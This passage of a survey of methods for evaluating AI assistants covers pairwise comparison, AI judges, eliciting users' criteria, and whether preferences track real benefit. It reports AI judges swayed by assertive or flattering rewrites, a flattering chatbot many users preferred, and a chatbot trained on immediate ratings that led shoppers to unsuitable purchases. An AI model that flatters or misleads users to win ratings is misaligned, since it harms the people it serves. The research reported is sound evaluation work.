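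Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflicts to people looking for different qualities when they rate and when they compare. Their evidence is a handful of comments that aren't clearly consistent. In their abstract, they say that people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, however, the people comparing preferred the denser answer and the raters marked it down.

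The format can still affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of the chatbot. The first selected its answers using a model trained on comparisons, and the second used a model trained on ratings. They measured how often each version beat an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the first version gained 11.2 percentage points over the original chatbot and the second gained 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. With 553 test questions, that 0.7-point difference means little, so only an evaluator who used comparisons would have favoured one version.

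### When the judge is an AI

Many evaluators now have an AI model judge the answers, which is faster and cheaper than asking people. This also changes what the scores measure, since an AI judge has no task of its own for the assistant to help with. Results for human voters don't necessarily apply to AI judges, or vice versa.

AI judges can be easier to mislead when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Across four open models used as judges, the rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two. When the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference changed in 9% of cases.

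When two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score in 85–93% of cases, but called them a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer broke some of the instructions. The judges usually identified the better answer in both formats until the researchers made the worse one more assertive. Comparisons then became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two of the three instructions, while the scores remained about as accurate as before. This suggests that the scores were not stable only because they were too coarse to register small differences.

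Comparisons by AI judges can also be circular. In a separate test, two Llama 3 models acting as judges sometimes preferred a first answer to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third. This happened in 7.6% of cases for one model and 10.8% for the other. Unlike in the example above with three groups of users, each inconsistency came from a single judge.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), a study from the following year, is much more favourable to pairwise comparison. An AI judge compared answers from 10 to 27 models on five benchmarks with known answers, without seeing the correct answers. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the judge's choices and checked the resulting rankings against the models' actual accuracy. On four of the five benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9, and only 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

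The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions, and the judge could answer only 4.9% of them correctly. When the judge compared answers side by side, 20% of pairs of models ended up in the wrong order, versus 38% when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Comparing helped most when the judge was weak, although direct marking was better for one of the four weak judges that Remeli and Hardt tested. With stronger judges, the two formats did about equally well on average.

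These results are compatible with the finding that judges are easily swayed. In nearly 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. One factor was whether a model kept repeating itself after giving its final answer. When Remeli and Hardt added repetition to one answer in these pairs, its chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. Adding repetition had no clear effect when exactly one answer was correct. But less accurate models tended to repeat themselves more, so penalizing repetition helped the judge rank the models correctly.

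Tripathi and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately gave the worse answer the more appealing style. This is closer to what happens when a developer trains a model to win comparisons, a situation Remeli and Hardt did not test. Their results also cover only questions with known answers, so they don't show that an AI judge can rank assistants by how well they plan a project or write a difficult email. An evaluator who wants to use an AI judge for such tasks can at least repeat the rewriting test by giving a sample of losing answers a more confident tone and counting how many now win.

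## How comparison brings out the criteria people judge by

A Bradley-Terry score shows how often people choose an assistant but not why. A developer who wants to improve the assistant also needs the reasons, but users often give vague answers when asked what they want. Someone asked to describe a good research assistant may say that it should be accurate and helpful, which is true of any assistant. But if she sees two answers to her own question, she may immediately say that she prefers the second because it cites sources for its figures.

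Comparing two answers probably brings out people's criteria because noticing a difference is easier than recalling every feature that might matter. People also forget to mention what they take for granted, and they may not know how good an answer can be until they see a better one.

### The repertory grid and joint evaluation

The American psychologist George Kelly described an interview method based on comparison, the repertory grid, in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955). He wanted to learn, in his clients' own words, how they saw the people around them. A client first named people in certain roles in their life, such as a parent, a friend and a disliked teacher. Kelly then picked three of them and asked in what important way two were alike and different from the third. The client might answer that two were relaxed and the third was always in a hurry. Kelly called such a contrast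 a construct. After several sets of three, the client applied every construct to everyone on the list, which produced a table of people and constructs.

An evaluator can ask someone to compare assistants instead of people. A programmer comparing three coding assistants might say that two start work right away, while the third asks before it changes a file. Asking her for both ends of the contrast helps show what she means, because the opposite of "fast" may be "slow" for one person and "careful" for another. The finished table can also show that two constructs are hard to tell apart, for example if she describes every careful assistant as slow.

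Experiments by the psychologist Christopher Hsee help explain why comparison changes what people pay attention to. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted to buy a used music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries, which Hsee calls joint evaluation, and the rest saw only one, which he calls separate evaluation. The table shows the average price they were willing to pay.

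| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. According to Hsee, students who saw only one dictionary therefore judged it mainly by its cover, while those who saw both could tell that 20,000 entries was relatively good. The $4 difference between the groups that saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole is very unlikely to be.

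A second experiment tested this explanation more directly. Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had excellent grades but had written only 10 KY programs, and the other had mediocre grades but had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate said they had a much clearer idea of how good the grades were than of how much experience the number of programs represented. Those who saw the candidate with better grades offered more than those who saw the other. Students who saw both candidates offered somewhat more to the experienced one, though that difference alone could be due to chance.

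These students gave prices and salaries without reasons, so the experiments don't show that people can say what changed their minds. The experiments do suggest that someone rating a single assistant will rely on features that are easy to judge in isolation, such as spelling or tone. If an assistant finds eight relevant studies, the user may not know whether that is good until another assistant finds twenty.

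Comparison can correct clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) used two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set judged it more favourably than people who saw only the larger set judged theirs, but people who saw both preferred the larger one.

But comparison can also make a difference seem more important than it will be in use. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side and then live with only one. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate how happy they would be with the sales, from 1 to 9. Students who compared several sales figures gave average ratings of 3.3 for 80 copies, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Students who saw only one of these figures gave average ratings of 7.1,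 7.6 and 7.9, differences that could be due to chance. Hsee and Zhang expect this exaggeration for differences of degree, such as a slightly higher salary, but not for differences of kind, such as the difference between an interesting job and a tedious one.

A user who compares two assistants side by side may care that one replies in two seconds and the other in three, although she would never notice the delay if she had only the slower one. However, an assistant that makes two mistakes in a hundred answers is better for her work than one that makes four, even if she feels no happier using it. To find out whether a difference matters in use, an evaluator can give each group of users a different assistant and compare the groups' results.

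### From choices to criteria

An evaluator can use comparison to find a person's criteria in five steps:

1. Choose pairs of outputs that clearly differ, preferably for tasks from the person's own work.
2. Ask which output the person prefers, and let them answer that both are good or both are bad.
3. Ask for the reason immediately, in the person's own words.
4. Group similar reasons into criteria. "It had links" and "I could see where the number came from" might both belong under ease of checking.
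5. Use the criteria to predict the person's choices on new pairs, and drop or reword any that predict no better than guessing.

The reasons a person gives for a preference can also show what they don't care about. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape, which suggests that its weight doesn't matter to them.

Suppose an analyst at a housing charity is choosing between two research assistants. When an evaluator asks what she wants, she says "accurate answers". The evaluator takes ten questions from the analyst's recent work and shows her both assistants' answers. The first assistant writes two or three sentences without sources, while the second writes a page and links every claim to a source. The analyst prefers the second assistant on seven questions, for reasons such as "I can check the figure before it goes in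 the report". She prefers the first on the other three because she "only wanted a rough idea". The evaluator groups her reasons into two criteria, ease of checking and brevity, and suspects that their importance depends on the task.

These ten pairs cannot confirm the criteria, because the answer with sources was always longer and she may have liked the detail rather than the links. For the new pairs, the evaluator edits the answers so that they differ in only one respect, and she makes ten choices of each kind.

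| Difference between the answers | Questions for a report | Quick questions |
|---|---|---|
| With or without sources (both short) | Chose sources 9 times | Chose sources 5 times |
| Short or long (both with sources) | Chose short 7 times | Chose short 9 times |

Someone with no preference would have about a 1% chance of choosing sources at least nine times out of ten, and about a 17% chance of choosing the short answer at least seven times. The analyst therefore probably wants sources for her reports and brevity for quick questions. She may also want brevity in answers for her reports, but that is less certain. If she does, a short answer with sources would suit her better than what either assistant now writes. No one could have learned this from the original vote of seven to three.

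The comparison would also miss any fault that the assistants share. If both answers leave out a recent change in housing law, she has no reason to mention it when she explains her choices. Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, let people reject both answers separately on each of five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness, but this option would help only if she noticed the fault. A better remedy is to add a third answer, written by a housing lawyer, because she could then see that the other two leave out the change.

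People may also invent their reasons afterwards. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't observe what caused their own choices and give a plausible explanation instead. In one demonstration, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position. The analyst might likewise believe that she chose an answer for its sources when its confident tone had swayed her.

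Testing the criteria on edited answers gives some protection against this. If adding sources to an otherwise identical answer changes her choice, the sources matter to her, whether or not she understood her earlier choices. The evaluator could also check whether she ever opens the links. If she doesn't, she may just find their presence reassuring. Even if a criterion predicts her choices perfectly, answers that meet it may not improve her reports.

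### Criteria that change during the evaluation

The five steps assume that a person has stable criteria for the evaluator to find. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people whose criteria changed while they worked. Nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for an AI model that extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They wrote criteria or accepted the tool's suggestions, and marked individual outputs as good or bad. The tool then selected the checks that best matched their marks.

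Shankar and colleagues call the changes "criteria drift". Participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two people at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

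The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful, and one of them discovered rules missing from the model's instructions. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

This supports the idea that people find their criteria by looking at outputs, but not the idea that they need to see them in pairs. The participants graded one output at a time. They could still compare outputs, because they could remember earlier ones and had looked over a table of all 100 before they began. Varied examples may matter more than the side-by-side format.

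Drift also makes the reasons harder to analyze. If a person's standards change halfway through, the early and late choices reflect different criteria, and an evaluator who pools them may infer a compromise standard that the person never held. Repeating a few of the first pairs at the end would reveal such a change. However, evaluators should not press people to be consistent. One participant twice gave an output a bad mark just to match earlier marks.

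*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied when people prefer comparing outputs to assessing each one directly. Fifteen practitioners at IBM wrote criteria for an AI judge. For direct assessment, they wrote a rubric and the judge applied it to each output. For pairwise comparison, they described what made an output better and the judge compared every pair. Each participant used both methods on three tasks: assessing summaries of an article, the inclusiveness of emails about an office party, and how faithfully a chatbot's answers followed a company document. They revised their criteria until they were satisfied, and ran 131 evaluations in total.

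Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison and four said that it depended on the task. Those who preferred direct assessment said it was clearer and gave them more control. One of them noted that a comparison ranks the outputs even when all of them are bad. Those who preferred comparison found it easier for qualities that are hard to define, such as what makes a summary good, and one liked writing a single sentence instead of a rubric. One participant who said it depended on the task would use a rubric to check compliance and comparisons to find the best output.

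It seems sensible, then, to compare outputs while the criteria are still vague and to assess them directly once the criteria are clear. This study supports that only indirectly, because participants instructed an AI judge rather than making all the comparisons themselves. They also ran about 0.7 more evaluations per task on average with direct assessment than with comparison. This could mean that rubrics encourage people to refine their criteria or that rubrics need more fixing.

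The study also shows that people can use the same word for different criteria. Some participants thought an inclusive email should mention every culture's holidays, others thought it should mention none, and one thought it should keep the cost of the gift exchange under $40. An evaluator who groups reasons by their wording would put all of these under "inclusiveness", although an email that satisfies one person might not satisfy another.

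Participants also often made their criteria too specific. One criterion for a good summary was that it described a dress worn by the actress Vivien Leigh, with its price and the date. That criterion is useless for judging summaries of any other article. Testing criteria on new pairs would expose this problem if the pairs came from different tasks.

Some participants changed their expected results after reading the AI judge's explanations. They may have learned something, since one said the judge had been more accurate than they were. But an evaluator who wants to know a user's own criteria should ask for the user's reasons before showing an AI's.

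### Recovering criteria from stored choices

Companies and researchers hold large collections of choices for which nobody recorded a reason. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to suggest what the criteria might have been. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write principles for a model to follow. Here the model starts from people's choices and works back to the principles:

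1. The model looks at one pair and the choice a person made, and proposes principles that could explain it.
2. After it has done this for many pairs, a program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often it agrees with the person's choice.
4. They discard principles that are rarely relevant or don't help, and keep the few that explain the most choices.

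To test the method, Findeis and colleagues first made up choices that followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. A model given the recovered principles reproduced 87% of the choices, compared with 38% without them. The test used the same 30 pairs from which the principles came, so it mainly shows that the method can find simple rules.

A harder test used people's choices between answers from AI models. The researchers derived principles from 65 pairs and had GPT-4o use them to predict the choices on 65 others. They then repeated the test with every choice reversed.

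| Choices to predict | GPT-4o without principles | GPT-4o with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 68% |
| Reversed | 27% | 66% |

On the original choices, the principles made the predictions slightly worse. GPT-4o's judgements already matched most of people's choices, so a short list of principles could add little. The reversed choices are more informative, because GPT-4o could get them right only by following principles that went against its usual judgement. The principles therefore captured some of the information in the choices, but not all of it, since reversing GPT-4o's unaided answers would have scored about 72%. When the researchers kept principles at random without testing them, accuracy on the reversed choices fell to 41%, so plausible principles were of little use without testing.

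Findeis and colleagues also derived separate principles for two users of Chatbot Arena. Each user's own principles reproduced that user's choices better than the other user's principles did (93% against 83% for one, 94% against 80% for the other). But these users had made only 12 and 9 choices, so the improvement over using no principles was about one choice for the first user and half a choice, on average, for the second. There were no new choices to test the principles on.

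Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start with the differences between the answers and look at people's choices only afterwards. For each collection of choices, they trained a small neural network to describe every pair by a few of 32 recurring differences, such as whether one answer uses emojis or refuses the request. A language model then put each difference into words. Finally, the researchers estimated how each one affected people's choices:

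log(odds that the first answer wins) = α + β × feature + γ × length

Here "feature" is how much more the first answer shows the feature than the second, and "length" is how many more words the first answer has. A positive β means that people tend to choose answers that show more of the feature, even after accounting for length. This is essentially the Bradley-Terry model with features of the answers in place of an overall score for each assistant.

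Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predicted choices in seven collections. On the C-statistic, where 0.5 means guessing, the features scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, which developers train to predict choices without explaining them. A few readable criteria thus achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so the result provides little evidence about how people choose between coding assistants.

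In one collection of comparisons, people also wrote down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues found that 60% of these reasons matched at least one of the roughly four features that distinguished the two answers, while 33% matched at least one of four features that did not distinguish them. So the reasons were usually about real differences. This does not answer Nisbett and Wilson's objection, because someone who invents a reason will naturally pick a difference they can see.

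AI systems are not yet a proven substitute for asking people for explanations. In the contest that Mikhailov and colleagues organised, the best system's explanations agreed with people's written ones only 33% of the time, according to an AI judge. The winning team used a very small model, so larger models may do better.

Stored choices also can't show whether people care about a criterion if the answers never differed on it. Movva and colleagues compared two collections whose participants had received the same instructions to start conversations about values. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In the other, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values, so people could choose between different content. An evaluator with only the first collection might conclude that people cared mostly about style, but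 could learn little about which values they preferred.

These averages can hide opposite preferences, as can a single score for each assistant. In the second collection, people generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

A criterion may predict choices well and still be mislabelled. In the same collection, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so people were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A developer who trained an assistant to avoid sustainability would make the assistant worse for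 anyone who asked about it.

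## Whether people prefer the assistance that helps them more

Developers often rank and train assistants on people's choices between two answers. The case for doing so rests on a short argument:

1. People can tell which of two options would help them more.
2. They choose that option.
3. So the option people choose is usually the one that helps them more.

The second premise fails if people choose for another reason, such as enjoyment. An evaluator can largely prevent this by asking them to pick the option they think will help more. The first premise is harder to ensure because it depends on what people know. Testing it requires recording people's preferences and measuring results. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 did both, for plans, memory aids and coding assistants.

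### Plans for maths and trivia questions

In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, 126 people used AI-written plans to help them answer 300 maths and trivia questions on a website called Planorama. Each question had two plans, which broke it into steps without giving any answers. For "Where was the first tsar born?", the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

Users picked which of two plans they expected to help them more, or called it a tie, and then got one of the two at random. They had three minutes per question, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the first attempt was right. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 uses of a plan.

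Random assignment matters because people who prefer a certain kind of plan may also be better at the task. If strong mathematicians prefer short plans and always get the plan they prefer, short plans will look helpful because of who uses them. But each plan was used only about seven times on average, so more of the stronger users could still have been assigned to one of the two plans by chance. No one could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time.

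Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the questions together. For accuracy, the model is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of answering this question with this plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A user whose skill equals the difficulty has an even chance of being right. A similar equation describes how long correct answers take. The model estimates each user's skill from their answers to about 35 questions on average. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower β is more helpful.

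Most users preferred the more helpful plan on 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, counting a tied vote as half. With 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so neither result is clearly better than guessing.

Some of the disagreement must come from errors in measuring helpfulness. With so few uses per plan, luck will sometimes make the worse plan look better. If the measurement identified the better plan 70% of the time, voters who always chose the better plan would agree with it only 70% of the time, and agreement of 54% would mean that voters were right about 60% of the time. The researchers fitted their model five times and got the same winners, but they used the same data each time, so this doesn't show that new users would produce the same results. The measurement does reflect some real differences between plans, because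 an AI agent that worked through the same plans did better with the one that had helped people more on 63% of the trivia questions, which is unlikely to be chance.

In a second test, Balepur and colleagues compared how users did when they happened to get the plan they had picked and when they got the one they had rejected. This comparison does not require knowing which plan in each pair was better. Accuracy and speed were about the same, so giving people their preferred plan helped them little, though this would also be true if most pairs of plans were about equally helpful. The researchers report a clear gap between the better and worse plans, but they sorted the plans by the same results they then compared, which guarantees some gap.

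Users seem to have relied partly on superficial features. They preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, maths plans with repetitive wording, and trivia plans that reused words from the question. Five such features explained 12% of the variation in choices for maths and 14% for trivia, but none of the variation in helpfulness for maths and 5% for trivia. For trivia, however, shorter plans did help more.

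One maths question asked users how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers in each. One plan used totals for all the games. Subtracting 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers leaves 135 points, which is 45 three-pointers, or 3 per game. The other plan first divided the total score by the number of games to get 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers.

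Most users preferred the plan with the totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right on the first attempt, while everyone who used the other plan did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users chose the more familiar method. The other plan keeps the numbers small, which presumably leaves less room for mistakes. The researchers picked this example from the 129 questions on which most users preferred the less helpful plan, so the gap in accuracy is probably larger than usual.

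Both basketball plans were correct, and this was typical. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by users and the AI agent to follow the least helpful plans, and most failed because they carried out a correct step badly. One user had to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven. People who read a plan in advance can check whether its steps make sense, but they will find it much harder to predict where they will make mistakes in following it.

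Each of these choices was between two plans for one question, but an evaluator ranking assistants pools choices over many questions, so even a slight tendency to pick the better plan could put the better assistant ahead. Pooling may be why AI judges' comparisons ranked models in nearly the order of their true accuracy on most of Remeli and Hardt's benchmarks. But pooling doesn't help if one assistant always has a feature that attracts votes, so an assistant that writes short plans could keep winning for their brevity however many people vote.

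### Memory aids and coding assistants

An earlier study by the same group, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), tested mnemonics for vocabulary in the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Each mnemonic linked a difficult word to a simpler one that sounds similar. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

The study analysed data from 45 students who used a flashcard app. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of two AI-written mnemonics and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The card came back until the student typed the right definition, and the app counted the attempts. When a student got a word right, the app could show both mnemonics and ask which would help them learn best. The researchers could pick a winner from each pair by ratings, by students' choices or by how few attempts students needed to learn the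 word. The table shows how often these winners matched, leaving out ties.

| Ways of picking the winner | Agreement | Pairs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 67.5% | 80 | 57–78% |
| Ratings and learning | 50.7% | 73 | 39–62% |
| Choices and learning | 40.7% | 59 | 28–53% |

In the last row, students preferred the mnemonic that helped them more in 40.7% of 59 pairs. That is 24 pairs, about five fewer than guessing would give on average. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a result at least this far from half about one time in five. The students' choices were not a good guide to measured learning, but there is no convincing evidence that they tended to prefer the mnemonic that helped them less.

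The measure of learning was also very noisy. Each pair had fewer than four responses on average, so one forgetful student could determine which mnemonic counted as having "helped more". Choices and ratings probably agreed better with each other because both reflect what students believed. At the level of individual students, ratings had almost no correlation with the number of attempts (r = −0.06), but that figure pools different words, and a hard word takes more attempts whatever the mnemonic. The attempts also measure short-term recall, and a student preparing for an exam needs to remember the word for longer.

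*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven AI models with 243 programmers, most of them students. Participants had 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks. Some worked without AI, and the rest had a single model that either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers treated accepting a suggestion or copying code from the chat as a sign of preference. The study made no pairwise comparisons, since nobody used two assistants.

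These signs matched how helpful participants later said the models were, but did not consistently match how fast participants worked. The table shows the three model families that the researchers tested in both forms. Participants without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task | +10 s | −64 s | −78 s |
| Code completions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
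| Chat replies copied | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating (1–10) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b had the lowest rating, although participants who used it worked faster than those who used the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Missing context may be one reason. More than half of those who commented on its code completions complained about this, for example saying that suggestions had little to do with their existing code. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the others'. Problems like these can lower people's opinion of an assistant without slowing their work much.

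This is weaker evidence against preferences than it may seem, because GPT-3.5 came first on every measure and only the order of the two CodeLlama models differed. The difference between accepting 5% and 9% of completions could be due to chance (p = 0.19), as could the time CodeLlama-34b saved compared with working without AI (p = 0.12). There is firmer evidence that chat users were faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, by an average of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%). Participants also rated chat as significantly more helpful than code completion, although they performed about equally well with both.

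Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still in the program up to a minute later, and the results did fit the measured times. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was kept more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. What programmers kept was therefore a better guide to those times than what they first accepted, perhaps because they had had time to try the code.

The tasks in all three studies were short. Questions in Planorama had a three-minute limit, and the coding tasks took about six minutes on average. People who work with an assistant for weeks have more chances to notice its faults. But a long project can succeed or fail for many reasons unrelated to the assistant, which makes the assistant's contribution harder to judge. So it is unclear whether people's preferences would match how much an assistant helps them more closely on longer tasks.

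### Choosing before and after use

Planorama's users chose between plans before trying either one, and some flaws appear only in use. One trivia question involved the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Most users preferred a plan that looked everything up in a single web search, but it led one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. Users could not have learned how the search tool would respond by reading the plans more carefully.

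This objection limits what we can conclude from Planorama, but it isn't a defense of most side-by-side voting. Voters have usually read both answers but not yet acted on either, so they are in much the same position as Planorama's users.

People's opinions of an assistant can change sharply once they learn how its help turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots. Each shopper needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only from the chatbot. The researchers had trained one chatbot on feedback that simulated customers gave straight after the chat, and the other on feedback given after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase.

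The human shoppers rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone rated the service again. The researchers scored a purchase without the feature as −1 and no purchase as 0. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

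| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Measured benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not distinguish the chatbots, but the second ratings were clearly higher for the more helpful one. Each person used and rated only one chatbot, so the study doesn't show which they would choose after trying both. The researchers also told buyers plainly whether they had got what they needed, whereas programmers aren't told how much time an assistant saved them. Using an assistant is therefore likely to correct people's mistakes about results they can see, such as a television with the wrong resolution, but not necessarily their mistakes about how much time it saves. After many hours of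 using AI, the developers in METR's study still believed it had made them faster.

Opinions of two assistants can also diverge more gradually. In a time-critical task in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), two groups each rated a different assistant over 20 scenes. One assistant's helpfulness ratings stayed stable while the other's declined, so a survey after the first few scenes would have understated the difference.

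People who have experienced only one option may be biased towards it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment on group decisions, some groups had an AI or human facilitator, while others had only a message or no facilitation. When asked what they would want if they repeated the task, participants tended to choose the option they had just experienced. Similarly, if a firm asks its staff which assistant they prefer, their answers may mainly reflect which one they already use.

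People who have tried several options may not choose the one with the best measured result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. Participants clearly preferred having an AI facilitator to having none, although the facilitators did not significantly increase agreement within the groups. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that 55% of 500 people who had tried three chatbots chose the flattering one, more often because they felt understood than because its advice was the most useful.

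In other recent studies, people preferred the assistance that helped them more. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) tested 13 clinical trial coordinators, who extracted information from trial plans with and without AI. They were faster and more accurate with AI, and most of the 12 who answered a survey afterwards preferred it to working by hand. This is good evidence that people can recognise a substantial benefit after trying both methods, but the sample was tiny. Participants were also choosing between AI and no AI, which is probably easier than choosing between two similar assistants.

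*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) also found agreement between preference and benefit, though less directly. People who studied with an AI model scored higher in an exam than people who used traditional resources, and 69% of participants named AI models as a preferred way to learn. But 67% named YouTube tutorials, so the preference for AI was weak. Twenty people left the traditional group before the exam and nine left the AI group, so the difference in scores may partly reflect who stayed.

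People can also clearly prefer one kind of assistance over another when both produce similar results. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants made similar progress on a problem-solving task with either of two kinds of AI assistance or with none, but those who had one kind formed a better impression of the AI than those who had the other.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger example. It gave 2,383 students a practice test for the GRE, an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then a second test. Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 side-by-side comparisons of lesson plans that the AI tutors had written. Bradley-Terry scores from these comparisons clearly separated most pairs of AI tutors, but the students' results did not. Average gains with the 12 AI tutors in the combined analysis ranged from 12.1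 to 16.0 percentage points, and these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.755). The experts particularly liked plans by Anthropic's Opus models, but students' average gain was highest with one Opus tutor and third lowest with another.

This doesn't prove that the tutors were equally good, because each tutor's average gain was uncertain by plus or minus two or three points. The experts also judged lesson plans rather than a whole hour of tutoring, and they weren't the ones learning. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped some tutors with low expert scores. In the maths section, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems gained more. These are only correlations, but if speed matters, the experts couldn't have judged it from a written plan.

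### Goals that the measured outcome leaves out

People who prefer the assistance with the smaller measured benefit may want something the researchers did not measure. In the study of charity discussions, for example, many participants liked how a facilitator summarised everyone's points. They may have valued an orderly discussion whether or not it led to more agreement.

Some people may also want to do part of the work themselves. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) asked participants who had decided how to allocate tasks whether they would have liked help with those decisions. Most showed no interest in help from an AI. Among those who explained why, the main reasons were that the task was simple enough or that the decision was theirs to make. A measure of how well they allocated the tasks would not capture the second reason.

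The same reply applies to RealHumanEval, since programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. It is much less convincing for Planorama, which asked users which plan would make them faster and more accurate and then measured both. Users had a reason to care about speed and accuracy, because the 12 best performers each won $50. But they had less reason to choose carefully, since their choice did not affect which plan they got, and some may have picked the plan that looked nicer.

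Even without hidden goals, an assistant can help with one result and not another. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game in which players with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it. When everyone then played unaided, those who had used AI averaged only 0.25 more discs per game than those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Players who had done better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 players). A player who prefers to have the AI is right if she wants to win the current game, but may be wrong if she wants to improve.

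When people prefer assistance that helps them less, an evaluator can always defend the choice by imagining some other goal it served. To make that defense testable, the evaluator has to name the goal, such as being less tired, and measure it. Balepur and colleagues accept that preferences matter in their own right and warn that training models only to be helpful could be paternalistic.

### The missing experiment

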